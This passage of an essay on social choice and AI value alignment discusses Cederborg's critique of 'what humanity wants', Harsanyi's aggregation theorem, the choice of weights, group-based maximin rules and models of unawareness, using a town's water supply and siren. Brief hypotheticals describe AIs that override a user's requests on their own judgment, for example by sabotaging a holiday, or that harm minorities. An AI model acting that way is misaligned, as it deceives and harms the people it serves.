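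5. "What humanity wants" therefore does not refer to any one thing.

Cederborg tests the difference between premises 1 and 2 by imagining an extrapolation that changes nothing. Extrapolating one woman this way gives back the same woman, who is a sensible starting point for improvements, while extrapolating humanity gives back billions of people who disagree, a collection that does not yet have wants of its own.

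For premise 3, he goes through several rules. An AI that follows majorities would hurt 49 percent of humanity as much as possible if a united 51 percent thought this would be "sort of nice". Another AI rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread, before adding them up. This is meant to stop anyone from gaining influence simply by using large numbers. But it gives great weight to someone like Bob, who assigns 1 to a single option and 0 to all the others. With N options, his variance is about 1/N, so rescaling it to 1 multiplies his numbers by about √N. A neighbour who assigns 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest has a variance of 1/4, so rescaling only doubles her numbers. With a million options, Bob carries as much weight as 500 such neighbours. An AI that could redesign the world or build its own successor would have vastly more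 than a million options, enough for Bob to outvote everyone alive.

Under another rule, a delegate bargains for each person as if a random draw will settle the vote. The others then have to make concessions to Bill, who thinks that everybody else deserves to suffer, and the more suffering he wants the AI to inflict, the more they will concede to stop him. Majority rule would remove Bill's power over the AI but give majorities a power that they lack under this rule.

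Cederborg thinks people miss the danger because they imagine a group that would object if an AI claiming to serve it began hurting its members. He gives the analogy of a man called Gregg, who wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave none of his cells alive. If an AI killed every cell in Gregg's body to carry out this wish, that would not show it had misread him, because a man and his cells are different kinds of thing. Cederborg thinks an entity made out of billions of people's wishes is just as different from any one of those people.

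His remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over the preferences that the AI adopts about them. He argues that no AI built to do what a group wants can meet this demand, and his proof uses the example of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer him not to like it, and the AI can change him without side effects. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has views about personal autonomy, and everyone agrees that the will of the group is to stop the knuckle-cracking. If the AI leaves Dave alone, it isn't doing what the group wants, but if it changes him, it has adopted a preference about him that he had no influence over.

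The case proves what Cederborg wants it to prove, but it also undermines premise 4. It works only because the group's will is clear in advance under any reasonable definition. Where every reasonable rule gives the same answer, "what humanity wants" seems to have a good meaning without requiring a group mind. Premise 3 supports only the narrower conclusion that the phrase has no definite meaning on questions where reasonable rules disagree. Those include many of the important questions, such as the informed town's choice of water.

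Sen proved in 1970 that a stronger version of the remedy, in which each person has the final say on some private matter, conflicts with weak Pareto if the rule must handle every possible set of rankings. In his example, a prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous novel, but would rather read it himself than let a more adventurous man enjoy it. The adventurous man would most like the prude to read it. If each controls his own reading, the adventurous man ends up with the book, although both would have preferred the prude to have it. Cederborg asks only for influence, not the final say, so the theorem does not refute him, but he would have to explain how much influence is enough.

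His demand has one advantage for people who are unaware of each other, because it works person by person. A night worker could ask the AI to let her sleep without knowing that ninety-nine others were asking for the same thing. A carrier would have just as much influence and would use it to ask for A.

### Whether one person is any different

Premise 1 of Cederborg's argument assumes that a single person wants definite things. *The self-unalignment problem*, another post about AI, disputes this. It models a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus a shared picture of the world and a mechanism, written Σ, that turns the parts' goals into actions. "What a person wants" could then mean whatever Σ produces, what the separate parts want, or the outcome of a better bargain between the parts than the one Σ now implements.

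The difference matters when an AI tries to help someone. Suppose a woman asks an AI to make her more productive at work. If it goes by the request alone, it may reason that she would work harder if she cared less about her friends, her family and art. If it instead looks past her requests to the parts of her behind them, it may go wrong in another way. When she asks for a nice place to go on holiday with her partner, it may decide that after years of reflection she would want to leave him, and book somewhere horrible to bring on the quarrel sooner. So with a single person, too, an outsider faces several candidates for what she wants and has no obvious rule for choosing among them.

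This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks extrapolating one person is straightforward, but it is less effective against Cederborg's contrast. The woman with the ruined holiday already has a working Σ, however imperfect, and she can come home and complain. Humanity has elections, markets and wars, which roughly turn many people's goals into outcomes, but none of these covers everyone, and people who lose out under one often appeal to another. *Humanity as an entity* proposes the opposite, putting all of humanity's contradictory desires into one self-aware AI and letting it work out what it wants. When those desires conflict, the AI is supposed to consult human values again about how to resolve the conflict. The post concedes that this process is not well defined and needs some starting rule, without which it would never produce an answer, and this is very nearly Cederborg's premise 2.

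*The self-unalignment problem* also raises a worry about ignorance. It cites a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that acts for several parties with different beliefs. The theorem covers policies that can't be improved for one party without making them worse for another, when each party judges by its own beliefs. Over time, such a policy must give increasing priority to whichever party's beliefs best predict what the machine observes. The post calls this somewhat cruel, because parts of a person could lose their say merely because they understand the world poorly. The same would apply to people. If the other residents came to suspect the water and the carriers did not, the machine would gradually give the carriers less priority as cases of illness appeared.

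### The unaware subgroup as a test case

Latent groups enter this dispute as supposed evidence that humanity wants nothing. The night workers have never thought of themselves as a group, the argument goes, so they cannot want anything together, and humanity is only a larger collection of the same sort. The argument can also run in the other direction, as a reductio against people who accept an aggregate utility function for humanity but would leave latent groups out of it:

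1. What a set of people want counts only if they know that they form a group.
2. The night workers do not know this, so what they want does not count.
3. Humanity does not know it either.
4. What humanity's members want therefore does not count, and the function for humanity has nothing to add up.

Someone who wants to keep the function has to give up a premise. Premise 1 is the obvious candidate, but premise 3 is also open to question. Nearly every adult knows that they belong to humanity, whereas no night worker has heard of the night workers as a group. Humanity fails only more demanding tests. Its members have not committed themselves to anything as a body, as Gilbert requires of a plural subject, and some of them, such as babies, do not know that they belong to it. A defender of premise 1 could therefore settle for a lower standard, counting a group if most of its members know that it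 exists, which would include humanity but not the night workers.

The lower standard has an odd consequence. Suppose the local newspaper prints a letter on Monday from a night worker who hates the siren, and by evening all hundred have read it and realised that they are not alone. Each still wants silence at noon, exactly as strongly as on Sunday. Yet by the lower standard, their wishes counted for nothing until they read the letter, and now count as those of a hundred people. The letter may well change what they can achieve, but it is hard to see why it should make their sleep matter more.

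An aggregate utility function does not in fact draw this distinction. Number the night workers 1 to 100 and the other residents 101 to 1,000. The total for an outcome x is then

W(x) = (u₁(x) + … + u₁₀₀(x)) + (u₁₀₁(x) + … + u₁₀₀₀(x)),

and it stays the same if the brackets go somewhere else or disappear. The sum has a term for each person and none for any group. Whoever computes it has to find all thousand residents and learn what each wants, but need not notice that a hundred of them have something in common.

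Lemieux already holds that humanity wants nothing, so he can accept step 4 as true. The reductio works only against people who count humanity but leave out the subgroup. It follows from Sen's work that the function can be useful without representing what a group wants. This answers a sceptic like Lemieux and applies to latent groups as easily as to humanity, but it doesn't establish which rule to use. Bob and Bill would still get their way under some rules, and the night workers could count fully in a sum and still lose a majority vote.

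The carriers need a different version of the argument, because they do rank the two supplies but do not know what is at stake. They should still be counted, as everybody else is. If people unaware of their stake were left out of the total, smokers' health would not have counted in any decision about tobacco made before researchers linked smoking to cancer. Most large decisions affect nearly everybody in some way they have not thought of, so such a rule would leave few people to count. Including the carriers does not settle whether supply A should be given a value of 10 or −40 for them.

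## How an aggregate utility function counts people

Nothing so far explains why anyone should add people's utilities rather than multiply them or look only at the lowest. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, said to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act for everyone it affects. Hilary Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that his readers "will search in vain" for his reasons. The economist John Harsanyi offered some in 1955, in a theorem whose premises don't involve addition.

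### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. In Greaves's version, the population is fixed and there are three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

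The axioms require a ranking to compare every pair of lotteries and contain no cycles. Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third must not change which of the two is better. And if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixtures of the first and third must be better than the second, and others worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any ranking that meets these axioms can be represented by utilities like those of the woman choosing between water supplies, where the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its results, weighted by their probabilities.

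Harsanyi's conclusion is that the overall value of an outcome x is a weighted sum,

V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

in which every weight a is positive.

An example with two residents shows where the addition comes from. The council might pay for double glazing for Nora, a night worker, and a bus pass for Dan, who works days. Each of them has a scale on which getting nothing is 0 and the best thing the council could provide is 1. Nora's glazing is worth g on her scale, and Dan's pass is worth p on his. On the overall scale, 0 is the outcome in which neither gets anything.

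Now compare two ways of tossing a coin. In one, heads gives Nora the glazing and Dan the pass, and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Nora the glazing and Dan nothing, and tails gives Dan the pass and Nora nothing. Either way, Nora has a 50 percent chance of her glazing and Dan a 50 percent chance of his pass. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so by premise 3 they are equally good overall:

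½V(both) + ½ × 0 = ½V(glazing only) + ½V(pass only).

Doubling each side gives V(both) = V(glazing only) + V(pass only). When Dan gets nothing, premise 3 also makes the overall ranking follow Nora's, so V(glazing only) = wg, where w is the overall value of Nora having her best outcome and Dan nothing. By the same reasoning, V(pass only) = vp for some number v, so V(both) = wg + vp. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give this proof in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, using fruit instead of council grants. They trace the addition to the laws of probability, which premise 3 carries over from gambles to people.

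Harsanyi wrote about what people prefer, while Greaves writes about what is better for them. This difference changes the result for the carriers but not for the night workers. If the rankings are preferences, premise 3 requires the town to choose water supply A, as Arrow's weak Pareto condition did. If the rankings concern well-being, A is worse for a hundred people and better for nine hundred, so premise 3 doesn't determine which supply the town should choose.

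### What the sum measures

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that predict choices between gambles. Sen objected that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum could be social welfare.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example of the difference this could make. Suppose well-being can be measured independently, and a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, it is about 3.2. Total well-being is ten in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but Harsanyi's sum favours the equal distribution. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, because a gain counts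 for more when it goes to somebody badly off. Harsanyi's premises are compatible with it. They imply that if it is good for people to be cautious in gambling with their own well-being, the overall ranking must also be averse to inequality.

John Weymark added in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) that even the sum is partly a matter of notation. The cubes of a set of utilities, for example, represent the same preferences as the utilities themselves. If the cubes are used instead, the overall function ranks every outcome as before but is no longer a plain sum of the new numbers.

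Harsanyi answered that if these utilities decide which policy is best, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that this misses Sen's point but thinks Harsanyi was right anyway. In her view, "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. One box may be bigger than another, but "twice as big" is ambiguous until somebody chooses whether to measure sides, faces or volume. Harsanyi likewise chose a meaning for well-being, so there was no earlier quantity for him to get wrong.

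Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, grant Sen his independent measure of well-being and reach a similar result. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's premises. Her ranking of riskless outcomes then follows both total well-being and, by the theorem, a weighted sum of utilities. If people's situations vary enough, the two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's well-being rises in a straight line with her utility, which rules out a square-root relationship. This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it won't persuade a prioritarian, who doesn't accept ranking outcomes by total well-being.

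The choice between a utilitarian and a prioritarian total matters little for people who are unaware of being a group, since both totals contain one term for each person. But it affects how much a heavy loss to a few people counts against small gains to many.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. In the example of Nora and Dan, w is the value of giving Nora everything and Dan nothing, and somebody has to judge that value before the calculation can start.

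The judgment can decide the result. Suppose each of the hundred night workers would gain 12 units from a silent noon, and each of the other nine hundred residents would lose 1, because they like to set their clocks by the siren. With equal weights, silence wins by 1,200 to 900, though it would lose a vote by nine to one. If the council gives the night workers half the weight, the siren wins by 900 to 600. Both sets of weights satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Leaving the weights out of the formula doesn't avoid the choice, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, and measuring the night workers' gains in units twice as large has the same effect as halving their weight.

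The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI acting for everyone should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. Critics of adding utilities often mention a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a sum would give it nearly everything. The post's author replies in the comments that the monster's utility could be multiplied by a small number. This solves the problem, but the same method could make anyone's utility count for almost nothing.

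*Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Nebel, 2022) argues that choosing weights doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's, because a weight can be a constant with its own units, like a price. A shop can add apples and milk on one bill by multiplying kilograms by one price and litres by another, without deciding how many litres equal a kilogram, though someone still has to set the prices.

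One way to fix the weights is to compare well-being between people directly and then add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given Harsanyi's premises, the same utility function of well-being then applies to everyone. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks such comparisons are possible and proposes the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. A drawback, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, is that someone who notices finer differences would gain more well-being from the same rise in income.

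Another way is to rescale each person's utilities so that her best option is worth 1 and her worst 0, then add them. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The rule treats people equally in one sense, but it can hide large stakes. With only two water supplies, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding is the same as taking a vote. Fully informed carriers would lose by 900 to 100, although they have far more at stake than anyone else. Adding a third option, no piped water, worth 0 to everyone on the original scale, would narrow the result to 900 against 820, though nobody would have changed her mind about A and B.

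People could also agree on the weights themselves. *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) describes a procedure in which two members at a time agree on an exchange rate between their utilities. If two of Nora's units equal one of Dan's, and three of Dan's equal one of Eve's, then six of Nora's equal one of Eve's. A chain of 999 such agreements would cover the whole town, and a night worker could take part through a neighbour who works days, without meeting another night worker. The carriers could bargain over rates too, but the procedure requires people to state their own utilities precisely, and the utilities the carriers stated would be wrong.

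Harsanyi's theorem may not determine separate weights for people who have the same utilities. The short proof assumed that the council could give Nora something without giving Dan anything, but a siren or a water supply reaches everyone. The theorem still holds for shared goods, but more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking. If two night workers have the same utility u for every option, weights of 1 and 1 give a total of 2u, and so do weights of 3 and −1. If all hundred night workers have the same utility for every available option, only their combined weight affects the ranking.

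### Why the grouping makes no difference

The night workers count in the sum whether or not they are really a group, because Premise 3 makes the overall ranking depend on how things are for individuals. Harsanyi meant it to exclude any interests that belong to a "superindividual state" or to "impersonal cultural values" rather than to particular people. A strict individualist such as Buchanan or Lemieux may doubt that anyone should compute the sum, but he can't object that it gives the night workers a collective mind, because it counts them as a hundred individuals who want to sleep.

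The total does not depend on how anyone divides the town. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Amrita Dhillon, 1995) requires a closely related property, called Extended Pareto. It applies to any division of a population into two groups, each with a ranking based on its members' preferences. If both groups' rankings place lottery A at least as high as lottery B, and one places A strictly higher, then the whole population's ranking must also place A strictly higher. A sum of utilities with fixed weights meets this requirement, because if A's total is at least as high as B's in both groups and strictly higher in one, it is higher overall.

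Voting by district is different. If four of nine residents want a silent noon, silence loses a single vote by five to four. If the residents are instead divided into three wards of three, with one vote for each ward, silence wins when two of the four live in one ward and two in another. It loses when three of them share a ward. Dhillon notes that most voting rules work in steps like these. Under such a rule, an official drawing a boundary can reduce the influence of people who don't know about each other, and they may never find out.

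A weighted sum can also fail Extended Pareto if the weights depend on everybody's preferences at once. A similar problem would arise if a council doubled the weight of any formally organized group, because the night workers' weight would change on the day they founded a society. The sum is unaffected by how people are organized only if each person's weight is also unaffected.

With equal weights, the hundred night workers contribute 1,200 units to the case for silence whether or not they have met. Each carrier also gets a term, but each would report 10 for A, which is wrong, and adding the terms together cannot correct it.

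### Rules that compare groups

Some rules do need a list of groups. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls proposed that inequalities should be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that he meant the least advantaged class and was concerned with basic economic institutions. Such rules are called maximin rules because they maximise the minimum. A simple group version would choose the water supply under which the worst-off listed group has the highest average.

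We can see what the list does by changing the town's figures so that supply A gives each carrier −5 instead of −40. A still makes them ill, but less severely. The other nine hundred residents still get 10 from A, and everyone still gets 8 from B. A now has the higher sum, with 9,000 − 500 = 8,500 against 8,000 for B.

Suppose the council lists two groups, the east and west sides of town, each with 500 residents, 50 of whom are carriers. Under A, each side's average well-being is (450 × 10 − 50 × 5) / 500 = 8.5, so A wins again. If the council adds the carriers to its list, their average under A is −5 and B wins, even though no resident's well-being has changed.

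| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all residents | 8,500 | 8,000 | A |
| Lowest group average, listing east and west | 8.5 | 8 | A |
| Lowest group average, with carriers also on the list | −5 | 8 | B |
| Lowest individual | −5 | 8 | B |
| Sum in which units below zero count three times | 7,500 | 8,000 | B |

The list does not have to name the carriers exactly. A group in which a share c of the members are carriers has an average of 10 − 15c under A, which falls below 8 when c exceeds two-fifteenths, or about 13 percent, compared with 10 percent in the whole town. If the council happened to list a neighbourhood of a hundred people with fourteen carriers, its average would be 7.9 and the council would choose B without knowing why that neighbourhood did badly. This could easily happen with a gene variant, since relatives often live near each other. The even split between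 east and west hides the carriers completely.

Under the maximin rule, a latent group can lose because nobody listed it, which cannot happen when utilities are summed. Whoever draws up the list has a good deal of power, and people who don't know they are a group can't ask to be on it. Later attempts to build a maximin rule into machine learning have the same problem.

The council could protect the carriers without listing any groups. If it compares only the worst-off individual under each option, it chooses B, but this rule is extreme. The council would still choose B if A gave 999 people 10 units and one person 7.9. A prioritarian sum is more moderate. If each unit below zero counts three times, A's total falls to 9,000 − 1,500 = 7,500, and the council chooses B. Like the utilitarian sum, this sum has one term for each person. But it requires the right number for each carrier, whereas with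 the group rule, the council could reach the right answer from a neighbourhood's poor average health, before any doctor had identified a carrier.

### Goods that people can enjoy only together

A sum over persons can also go wrong if each person's gain is calculated separately. A hundred people in the town might each have learned a minority language from a grandparent and believe they are its last speaker. An evening class would keep the language alive, but only if at least thirty of them came. If the class runs, each speaker gains 6 units. Attending alone is worth nothing, so calculating the gains separately would miss this benefit.

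An official who asks what a place in the class would be worth to each speaker by herself gets a hundred zeros, but one who considers the whole outcome, with the class running, gets 600. The second calculation is correct because a utility in Harsanyi's theorem belongs to a complete outcome, including what happens to other people. Harsanyi allowed that other people's incomes may make a person better or worse off even when her own stays the same. The formula can therefore count the value of a shared language. But somebody has to think of the class before anyone can assign it a utility, and that means noticing that there are a hundred speakers. This wasn't necessary for the night workers, because a silent noon was already one of the options and each of them wanted it for herself.

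Some people value a language in a way that no sum over persons can capture. If two futures are equally good for every individual, Premise 3 implies that they are equally good overall, even if in one of them the language dies because the speakers' grandchildren are content to speak something else. Someone who disagrees can argue that a person is worse off, perhaps a grandchild who cannot read her family's letters, and the sum can include that. Or they can hold that the death of a language is bad even if it is bad for nobody. That is the "impersonal" cultural value that Harsanyi excluded, so they would have to reject his premise. This view isn't absurd, but it is a claim on behalf of the language, and the sum can count the hundred speakers in full without it.

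### Bargaining

Organisation matters most when people bargain. A common rule gives each side what it could get without a deal, plus half of whatever remains. Suppose the council has 12 units of benefit to divide between the daytime residents, who have an association, and the night workers, whose need for sleep stays the same throughout. If the night workers send nobody, the association takes all 12. If they send a spokesman, but the association could get 8 from the council anyway, the association gets 10 and the night workers get 2. If the night workers are organised well enough to block the whole plan, so that neither side gets anything without a deal, each side gets 6.

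A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that an AI should leave nobody worse off, in expectation, than they would have been without it. In his example, one agent wants the universe full of paperclips and another wants it full of staples, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war between them. Neither would accept an AI that made only the other's favourite, but both would accept one that chose by coin toss, which gives each a 50 percent chance. An AI that honours the guarantee must therefore rank the coin toss above both of its possible results. This violates expected utility theory, in which a lottery can't be better than all of its possible results. Such a guarantee can conflict with Harsanyi's second premise, and an AI that follows the guarantee need not be maximising any weighted sum.

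The commenter's reason for the guarantee is that people who expect to lose might try to shut the project down. He adds that the project's designers could limit the guarantee to people with the power to do so, which would leave out a hundred strangers. Another commenter replies that an AI could make some people worse off without provoking resistance if they cannot predict that they will lose. The first commenter answers that people would then study the design to find out. The carriers would also have to know about the variant. If the guarantee exists only to prevent resistance, their ignorance is a reason not to offer it to them.

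## Preferences and interests of people who do not know what is at stake

Supply A is worth either 10 or −40 to a carrier, depending partly on what her ignorance consists of. An observer could mistake several other states of mind for unawareness, and each should be entered differently in the sum.

### Four residents with no stated preference

Suppose the council could fit a filter that removes traces of several substances from supply A, and four residents have never said whether they want it. Ines has read the leaflet and is indifferent, so a pound off her water bill would be enough to decide it for her. Omar cannot decide, because the filter would make the water cleaner but would also mean draining a pond that his grandfather dug. A pound off his bill would not help him choose. Philosophers often use this test to tell indifference from incomparability, since a small improvement to one option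 is enough to decide between options a person values equally, but not between options they cannot compare.

Ruth suspects, but is not certain, that something in the water makes her unwell, and she would pay for a test. Mira carries the variant but has never heard of the substance that harms her. She would see no point in a test, however cheap, because she has no suspicion to check.

| Resident | State of mind | Sign of it | What a sum could use |
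|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Indifferent | A small discount decides her | The same utility with and without the filter |
| Omar | Unable to compare | A small discount changes nothing | A range of utilities, or nothing |
| Ruth | Uncertain | She would pay for a test | An average weighted by her probabilities |
| Mira | Unaware | She has no use for a test | No view of hers about the substance |

Omar is already a problem for the sum because Harsanyi's premises require each person to rank every pair of options, and he does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list interval-valued utilities, which give an option a range instead of a single number, as one way to model people like him. Mira ranks the supplies easily but leaves something out.

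The substance lowers each carrier's utility by 50 units, from 10 to −40. An official may be tempted to leave this effect out and enter zero because no carrier has complained. A's total would then be 10,000, more than B's 8,000. If she enters −50 for each carrier, A's total falls to 5,000. Zero would be correct for Ines, who has considered the filter and found that it offers her no benefit.

Unawareness is hard even to detect with a questionnaire, because asking about a thing brings it to mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who had not foreseen that a disease like AIDS could exist. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realized at once that she did not know.

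### Why standard models have no room for Mira

Economists usually describe what a person knows with a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. The person considers some of these states possible, and she knows a fact if it holds in every state she considers possible. A list for Mira might contain one state in which the substance harms her and one in which it does not. She is uncertain, like Ruth, if she considers both possible, and sure that the water is safe if she considers only the harmless state possible. Neither case describes someone to whom the possibility of harm has never occurred.

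Some economists hoped to represent unawareness by letting people reason imperfectly about the list of possible states. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog, so a silent night means that neither came. Watson hears nothing but doesn't draw this conclusion, and still thinks that a man, a dog or neither might have come. He doesn't know that a man came. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he still considers possible the state in which the dog barked and alerted him. This double ignorance looks like that of someone who has never thought of the possibility.

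But the silent night is the only state in which Watson is unaware of the human intruder, so in the model "Watson is unaware of the intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event. Since Watson is aware of the possibility that nobody came, he must also be aware of being unaware of the intruder, which makes no sense.

Dekel and colleagues proved that the trouble is general. They ask for three properties:

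- If a person is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Mira may well know that there are things she has never thought of. The second property only prevents her from knowing which they are.

Let E be the event that the substance harms her, and U the event that she is unaware of E. Suppose U holds.

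1. By the third property, she is unaware of U.
2. By the first property, applied to U, she doesn't know that she doesn't know U.
3. By the second property, she never knows U, so "she doesn't know U" holds in every state.
4. There is therefore something that holds in every state and that she does not know.

Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state. Under that assumption, step 4 is a contradiction and Mira cannot be unaware of anything. An economist could drop the assumption but still assume that people know whatever follows from what they know. But whatever is true in every state follows from any fact, so Mira could then be unaware of something only if she knew nothing at all.

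Dropping both assumptions does not help much either. It seems reasonable to require that anyone who is aware of the noon siren knows that if the siren sounds, it sounds. But a standard model identifies a statement with the set of states in which it is true. This triviality about the siren is true in every state, as is any triviality about the substance, so the model treats them as the same statement. By step 4 Mira does not know that statement, so she must be unaware of the siren and of everything else.

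Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the economist's descriptions of the world and Mira's, although hers ought to be less complete. In an appendix, they sketch a model with separate states for Mira's point of view, in which "the substance harms carriers" is neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a general model for several people, with different state spaces for richer and poorer vocabularies. A doctor in this model can reason about a patient who lacks one of the doctor's concepts. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) instead keeps the ordinary list of states and weakens the assumption that people know whatever is true in all of them.

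The theorem is therefore a reason not to infer Mira's state of mind from her probabilities, though it does not make unawareness mysterious. An ordinary decision model would represent both Mira and a toxicologist who had tested the water and mistakenly passed it as assigning zero probability to the water being harmful. But the toxicologist has considered the harm and rejected it, while Mira has never considered it.

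### What a letter from the laboratory would change

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a person uses new evidence to rule out some states and rescales the probabilities of the rest. She can't add a state this way or raise a probability from zero. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) built a theory of the opposite case, where a person's list of possibilities grows. They start from the actions she knows she can take and the consequences she has thought of. A state assigns one consequence to every action, so two actions and two consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 states. If she thinks of a third consequence, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. If she thinks of a third action instead, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

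Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans after the voyages to America. The nuclear chain reaction of 1942 was a new action with familiar consequences, such as electricity and explosions. People can also discover that an action they know leads to a consequence they know. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but they didn't realize the two were connected.

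Like the doctors, Mira knows what it is to drink from supply A and what it is to be ill, but has not connected the two. Karni and Vierø treat such a link as something the person can conceive of but believes impossible. This does not quite describe Mira, who has never considered the link, but the theory still describes what she should do once she hears of it. The probabilities of her old states shrink but keep the same ratios to one another, and her ranking of gambles over consequences she already knew does not change.

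Suppose she has never tasted supply B. She thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it tastes as good as A, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 25 percent chance that it tastes flat, which would be worth 2. B is then worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, as in the original table, and she prefers A. A laboratory writes to her about the variant, and she decides that there is a 50 percent chance that A will make her ill. The probabilities of her two old states fall to 37.5 and 12.5 percent, still in a ratio of three to one. If being ill is worth −40 to her, and the variant has no bearing on how B tastes, B is still worth 8 but A is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15, so she switches to B.

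If the probability of illness is p, A is worth 10 − 50p, which is less than 8 when p is above 4 percent. The theory doesn't specify what p she should use. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, because it doesn't supply people's starting probabilities either.

The rule about gambles is an axiom, and real people may break it. For example, a frightening letter could make someone more cautious about everything. But if the rule is roughly right, the letter changes which water Mira chooses without changing how much she minds being ill. The rule would help less if the substance caused a condition that nobody had imagined, because she would have no earlier ranking of it to keep. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended the theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and assigned utilities even to consequences that nobody can describe. Someone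 who expects such discoveries might pay a little extra for whichever supply people had been drinking longest, without any particular danger in mind.

### Whether she already wants the safer water

If a preference is a conscious ranking, Mira has none about the variant, because she has never made the comparison. This view excludes too many preferences, though it fits how people talk about making up their minds. On a strict version, the night workers have no preference about the siren at noon, the one time of day when it matters to them, because they are asleep. The view also implies that nobody prefers bread to gravel until the choice comes up.

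On the main alternative view, a preference is a disposition to choose, feel or judge in certain ways when the occasion arises. A night worker can prefer silence while she sleeps, just as a glass is fragile while it sits in its box. But Mira has two dispositions that conflict. She will take A if somebody offers her both supplies today, and B if somebody tells her about the variant first. Anyone who says she really prefers B has to explain why the disposition that depends on her being told about the variant should count for more.

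The best explanation is that the letter would not give her a new aim, since she would already refuse a glass labelled poisonous. A man who would come to love opera after ten years of lessons is different, because nothing he cares about now gives him a reason to want it. His indifference is therefore not a mistake, whereas Mira's choice of A is a mistake by her own standards, like Ahmed's preference for leaving home at six.

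The reasoning can be put in three steps:

1. Mira prefers being well and drinking slightly duller water to being ill and drinking slightly nicer water.
2. Supply B would give her the former and supply A the latter.
3. She therefore prefers what B would bring about to what A would bring about.

In Harsanyi's theorem, utilities belong to complete outcomes, and the complete outcome of choosing supply A includes Mira's illness. She already ranks that outcome low and is wrong only about which supply leads to it. A critic may still object that step 3 swaps one description for another. What people want depends on how it is described, and a woman who wants "the nice water" does not thereby want "the water that makes me ill" or its opposite. This objection would be strong if the aggregate function needed her attitude to the words "supply A".

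On this reasoning, the −40 in the table reflects her preferences as well as her well-being. She has no preference about supply A, but she does have one about being ill. A sceptic who says that the carriers have no relevant preference is therefore wrong about most of them, because their preference about an end bears on means they have never considered.

The exact number is harder to defend. Mira may never have weighed a slow illness against the taste of water, and she might struggle to say whether avoiding the illness was worth 20 units or 60. This vagueness matters little here, because A's total stays below B's as long as A is worth less than −10 to each carrier, but it could easily change the answer in a closer case. Nobody in the town knows that step 2 is true, so the council could respect everyone's ends completely and still choose A.

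### Answers that do not express a preference

When people are asked what they want, some give answers that don't reflect a settled preference. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who were interviewed about the same issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private industry, the changes looked as if a small minority held firm views and everyone else answered at random. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen later argued that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than a lack of opinions.

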